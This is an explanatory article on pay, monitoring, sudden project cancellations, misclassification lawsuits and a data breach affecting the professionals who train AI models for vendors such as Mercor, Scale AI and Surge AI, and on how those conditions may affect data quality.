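Suppose a developer pays a vendor $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time, and the vendor pays the lawyer $65. Under US accounting rules, the vendor reports the full $100 as revenue if it controls the service before delivering it, but only its $35 fee if it just arranges the deal. Two vendors that keep the same amount can therefore report very different revenues, so gross profit is a more useful figure for buyers and investors comparing them.

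In November 2025, Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to the professionals it hired, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year. This money would count towards Mercor's gross revenue but would not be available to pay its own staff or investors.

### Advertised rates

Members of the public earn the least, and their pay is the hardest to compare because panels usually set it for each survey. HUMAINE's participants received £9 an hour, or about $12.

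For skilled raters and experts, *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs collects the hourly rates posted on vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated a rate. Among roles open to US residents, the widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour, 12.5 times Volga Partners' $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For red teaming, pay ranged from $50 an hour at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

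AITraining.jobs also compares narrower fields:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

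These gaps are wide enough that a professional should compare several platforms before accepting an offer, and that a developer can't infer an expert's quality from the price. But they don't mean that one company pays 10 times as much as another for the same accountant. One platform may want senior bankers and another bookkeepers, and the narrower comparisons may include roles in countries where wages are lower. A median of advertisements also gives a role for one person the same weight as a role for a thousand.

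The rate card has no separate figure for skilled raters because it sorts roles by field and language, not by whether they require a credential. Platform medians for roles in English, which include expert work, range from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. Surge AI has offered up to $1,000 an hour for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot.

### What people actually earn

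Workers can earn less than the advertised hourly rate because some of their hours are unpaid or paid at a lower rate. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour to mathematicians for writing questions that a model can't answer. Half of the tasks involved reviewing other people's questions for $25 an hour, and a writer earned nothing for a question if the model solved it quickly. A mathematician who spent 10 hours a week on each kind of task, with four of the writing hours unpaid, would earn 6 × $50 + 10 × $25 = $550 a week, or $27.50 an hour.

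Waiting also lowers the real rate. For AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union of workers at Google's parent company and an advocacy group surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. For someone with the median wage and paid hours,

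real hourly pay = ($15 × 29) / (29 + unpaid hours)

The effective hourly wage is $13.59 with three unpaid hours a week and $11.76 with eight. AWU-CWA and TechEquity calculate annual earnings of $22,620, assuming 52 weeks at the median wage and hours. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

The survey is better evidence that such conditions exist in the United States than of how common they are. Even a random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points, and a union campaigning on these issues may hear more from dissatisfied workers.

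Mercor's payments suggest that many of its workers don't have full-time hours either. Dzieza reports that around 30,000 people work on the platform each week. If they shared $1.5 million a day, the average would be about $250 a week for five paid days or $350 for seven. At $50 an hour, that is five to seven hours of work a week. This is a rough estimate because the worker count and the payment total come from different months. It is also an average, so some people may work nearly full-time while many do a few tasks.

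### Projects that stop without notice

Katya, a former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed under a pseudonym, joined a Mercor project that paused after two days and ended a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed. Managers on that project announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and workers rushed to finish as many as they could before the tasks ran out. A third project resembled the first, but paid $8 an hour less and required her to find prompts that the model failed on in the same amount of time.

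Other professionals describe similar interruptions. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in an essay featured by Longreads that she was "hired and fired on seven different projects" across four platforms between February and April 2026. Workers on Surge AI's platform sometimes learn they have lost their jobs only when they find their task list empty. One man who had been teaching voice models to speak with appropriate feeling couldn't ask why because the support button had also stopped working.

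About 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the project would run until the end of the year, but ended it in early November 2025 and invited them to a new one, which offered the same work at $16 an hour and no longer had team leaders or help channels. Dzieza reports that $16 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue. Wilkins's *Short Changed* also describes the cancelled contracts and lower rates, and quotes a worker who found the work demoralising but needed the income.

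Mercor told Dzieza that project-based work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. It told Fowler that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. These replies address the pauses better than the pay cut, since Meta's videos still needed tagging.

Developers cause much of the interruption to contractors' work. A developer typically buys a batch of data, in chemistry for example, pauses the project while it tests the effect on its model, and then either asks for something slightly different or stops buying. Vendors often don't know what the developer will decide, and they pay nothing to keep extra contractors waiting.

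A change in the instructions can also lead to a pay cut. Suppose a vendor charges $200 per task, pays workers $70 an hour and expects each task to take two hours, which leaves it $60. If new instructions raise the time to three hours, wages come to $210 and the vendor loses $10 on every task. To keep its $60, it must renegotiate the price, cut the hourly rate to about $47, or push workers to finish in two hours. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said demands rose while time limits and pay fell.

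### Deadlines, monitoring and training

Mercor tracks its workers' time with a program called Insightful, which records their computer activity. Chris, a television producer, told Dzieza that it prompted him to confirm that he was working if he had not typed for a few minutes, and that his pay could be reduced for time it classed as unproductive. He saw colleagues apologise for exceeding a target time and disappear from the project the next day. He began to switch the program off while reading instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he ran over the target.

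Vendors say they need this software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. A rater who bills five hours for pasting in a chatbot's answer cheats both the vendor and its customer, so some monitoring is reasonable. But measuring typing is a poor way to assess work that is mostly reading and thinking.

More than half of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents who had target times felt these were often too short to complete a task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The report also describes unpaid training time and unclear measures of performance. Some of Mercor's professionals also had trouble getting guidance. When Chris asked a manager for help, he received a picture of a dog rolling its eyes and advice to use his judgement.

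### Lawsuits over employment status

Vendors usually treat these workers as independent contractors, who in the United States generally have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Several lawsuits allege that they are really employees. Under California's test, a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

- the worker is free from its control and direction
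- the work is outside its usual business
- the worker runs an independent business of the same kind

Under the ABC test for independent contractors, a vendor that sets target times, requires workers to follow detailed guidelines and records their screens will struggle to prove that they are free from its control. Loosening its quality checks would not be enough, because a company that sells labelled data must also show that labelling is outside its usual business.

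In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in San Francisco. He alleged that it took screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement covers people who worked for the company while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, according to King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases. The court has given the settlement preliminary approval. Because the parties settled, the case didn't establish whether data workers are employees.

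The US Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale AI but dropped the investigation in May 2025, on the day another former worker sued, Gazetteer SF reported.

Mercor faces similar claims. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against it within six months, according to Dzieza. Another, White v. Mercor, began in a Texas federal court on 8 May. It alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, Koo (2026) reported in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. In the latest reported step, Mercor asked the judge in June to send the dispute to arbitration, Morse (2026) reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. A private arbitrator would then decide the claim, often for one worker at a time, which could prevent a class action.

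### The Mercor data breach

The breach that led Meta to pause its work with Mercor came through LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to AI models. SC Media reported that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. According to the complaint that the law firm Hausfeld helped to file, the intrusion happened on or about 24 March 2026, and the attackers took about four terabytes of data. Besides the interview recordings and identity documents, the data reportedly included 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, some with Social Security numbers, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data.

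The first class action followed on 1 April and put the number of people affected at more than 40,000, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that there were at least seven by 22 April. Hausfeld's complaint alleges poor security, and also that Mercor scored candidates with AI and showed customers profiles that the candidates could not properly see, correct or challenge. No court had tested these allegations when the accounts were published in the spring.

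### Do these conditions make the data worse?

Researchers have measured some of the likely effects. Hakimi and colleagues' raters agreed much more often after two clear questions replaced a vague one, so contradictory instructions probably make experts' data less consistent too. Extra money is less certain to help. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with AI suggestions, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was small and the study was short, so the result may not apply to paying a living wage.

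The evidence on deadlines and sudden dismissals comes mainly from workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems, but they asked people about their jobs and did not test the labels those people produced.

One of Dzieza's interviews shows how a deadline can spoil data, though a single case can't show how often this happens. A retail expert had to write requests that a model couldn't fulfil, and her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots for ideas, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The customer, who was paying for human expertise, received work partly produced by chatbots.

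Unpaid work can also mislead managers. If a rubric takes five hours but anxious workers log only three and a half, the target will look realistic in the records, and managers may make the next one even shorter.

Unexplained dismissals can hide faulty guidelines, because a rater who doesn't know the reason can't point out that an unclear rule caused the mistakes.

Comparing error rates before and after Mercor cut pay on the Instagram project would not isolate the effect of pay, even though the task stayed the same. The help channels disappeared at the same time, and the people who accepted $16 may have differed from those who left.

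A developer could measure the effect of deadlines by randomly giving raters either five hours or three and a half per task. Reviewers who didn't know the deadline would then count the tasks with serious errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of such tasks from 10% to 15%, the developer would need about 680 tasks under each deadline, and more if each rater completed several. That is about 5,800 hours of work, but a large project involves that much anyway, and the developer would keep the data.

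### The case for the work

Many of the people who criticise these jobs also value them. Katya enjoyed her first project and said it was like having a real job. A playwright told Dzieza about earning $10,000 a month. Chris lost regular television work after the producers began drafting episodes with ChatGPT, and training AI became his only income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more, though it describes even the best-paid professionals as expendable.

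AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found that workers value flexible and accessible work. How flexible it is depends on who chooses the hours. If a rubric is due in a week, a parent can work on it after the children are in bed. But one screenwriter and single mother had to choose between spending the evening with her child and taking tasks that appeared at 7 p.m. and ran out quickly. Vendors could keep much of the benefit of flexible work by reserving tasks for particular people and paying them for time on call, although developers would then have to pay for some idle hours.

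### Training a possible replacement

In the survey of 160 data workers, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Futurism reported that a video editor who rates clips for Mercor joked about training AI to replace their own job. Journalists also do this work. One who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and people to its fuel, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

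The training jobs themselves can disappear. A linguist had steady work writing rubrics for questions that models couldn't answer. Late in 2025 the models began to find the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one. The project ended, and five months later he was still out of work. His experience shows that the models had learned to answer his questions, but it is weaker evidence that they could do the rest of a linguist's job.

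Professionals who take the work can reasonably argue that refusing would achieve little. If a vendor needs 100 lawyers and 1,000 apply, one lawyer who refuses loses the income and the developer still gets its data. But all 1,000 may end up worse off, because each contributor is paid once, while the developer can use the trained model for years and sell it to the contributors' employers.

The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that workers may need organisations similar to unions, and some form of collective ownership of the data, to stop companies playing them off against each other. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, pointed out the main difficulty, which is that vendors can recruit where people will work for less. Collective bargaining would therefore have the best chance among people whose knowledge is scarce and tied to a place, such as lawyers who know how a particular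 state's courts work, and would be much harder for people who tag videos.
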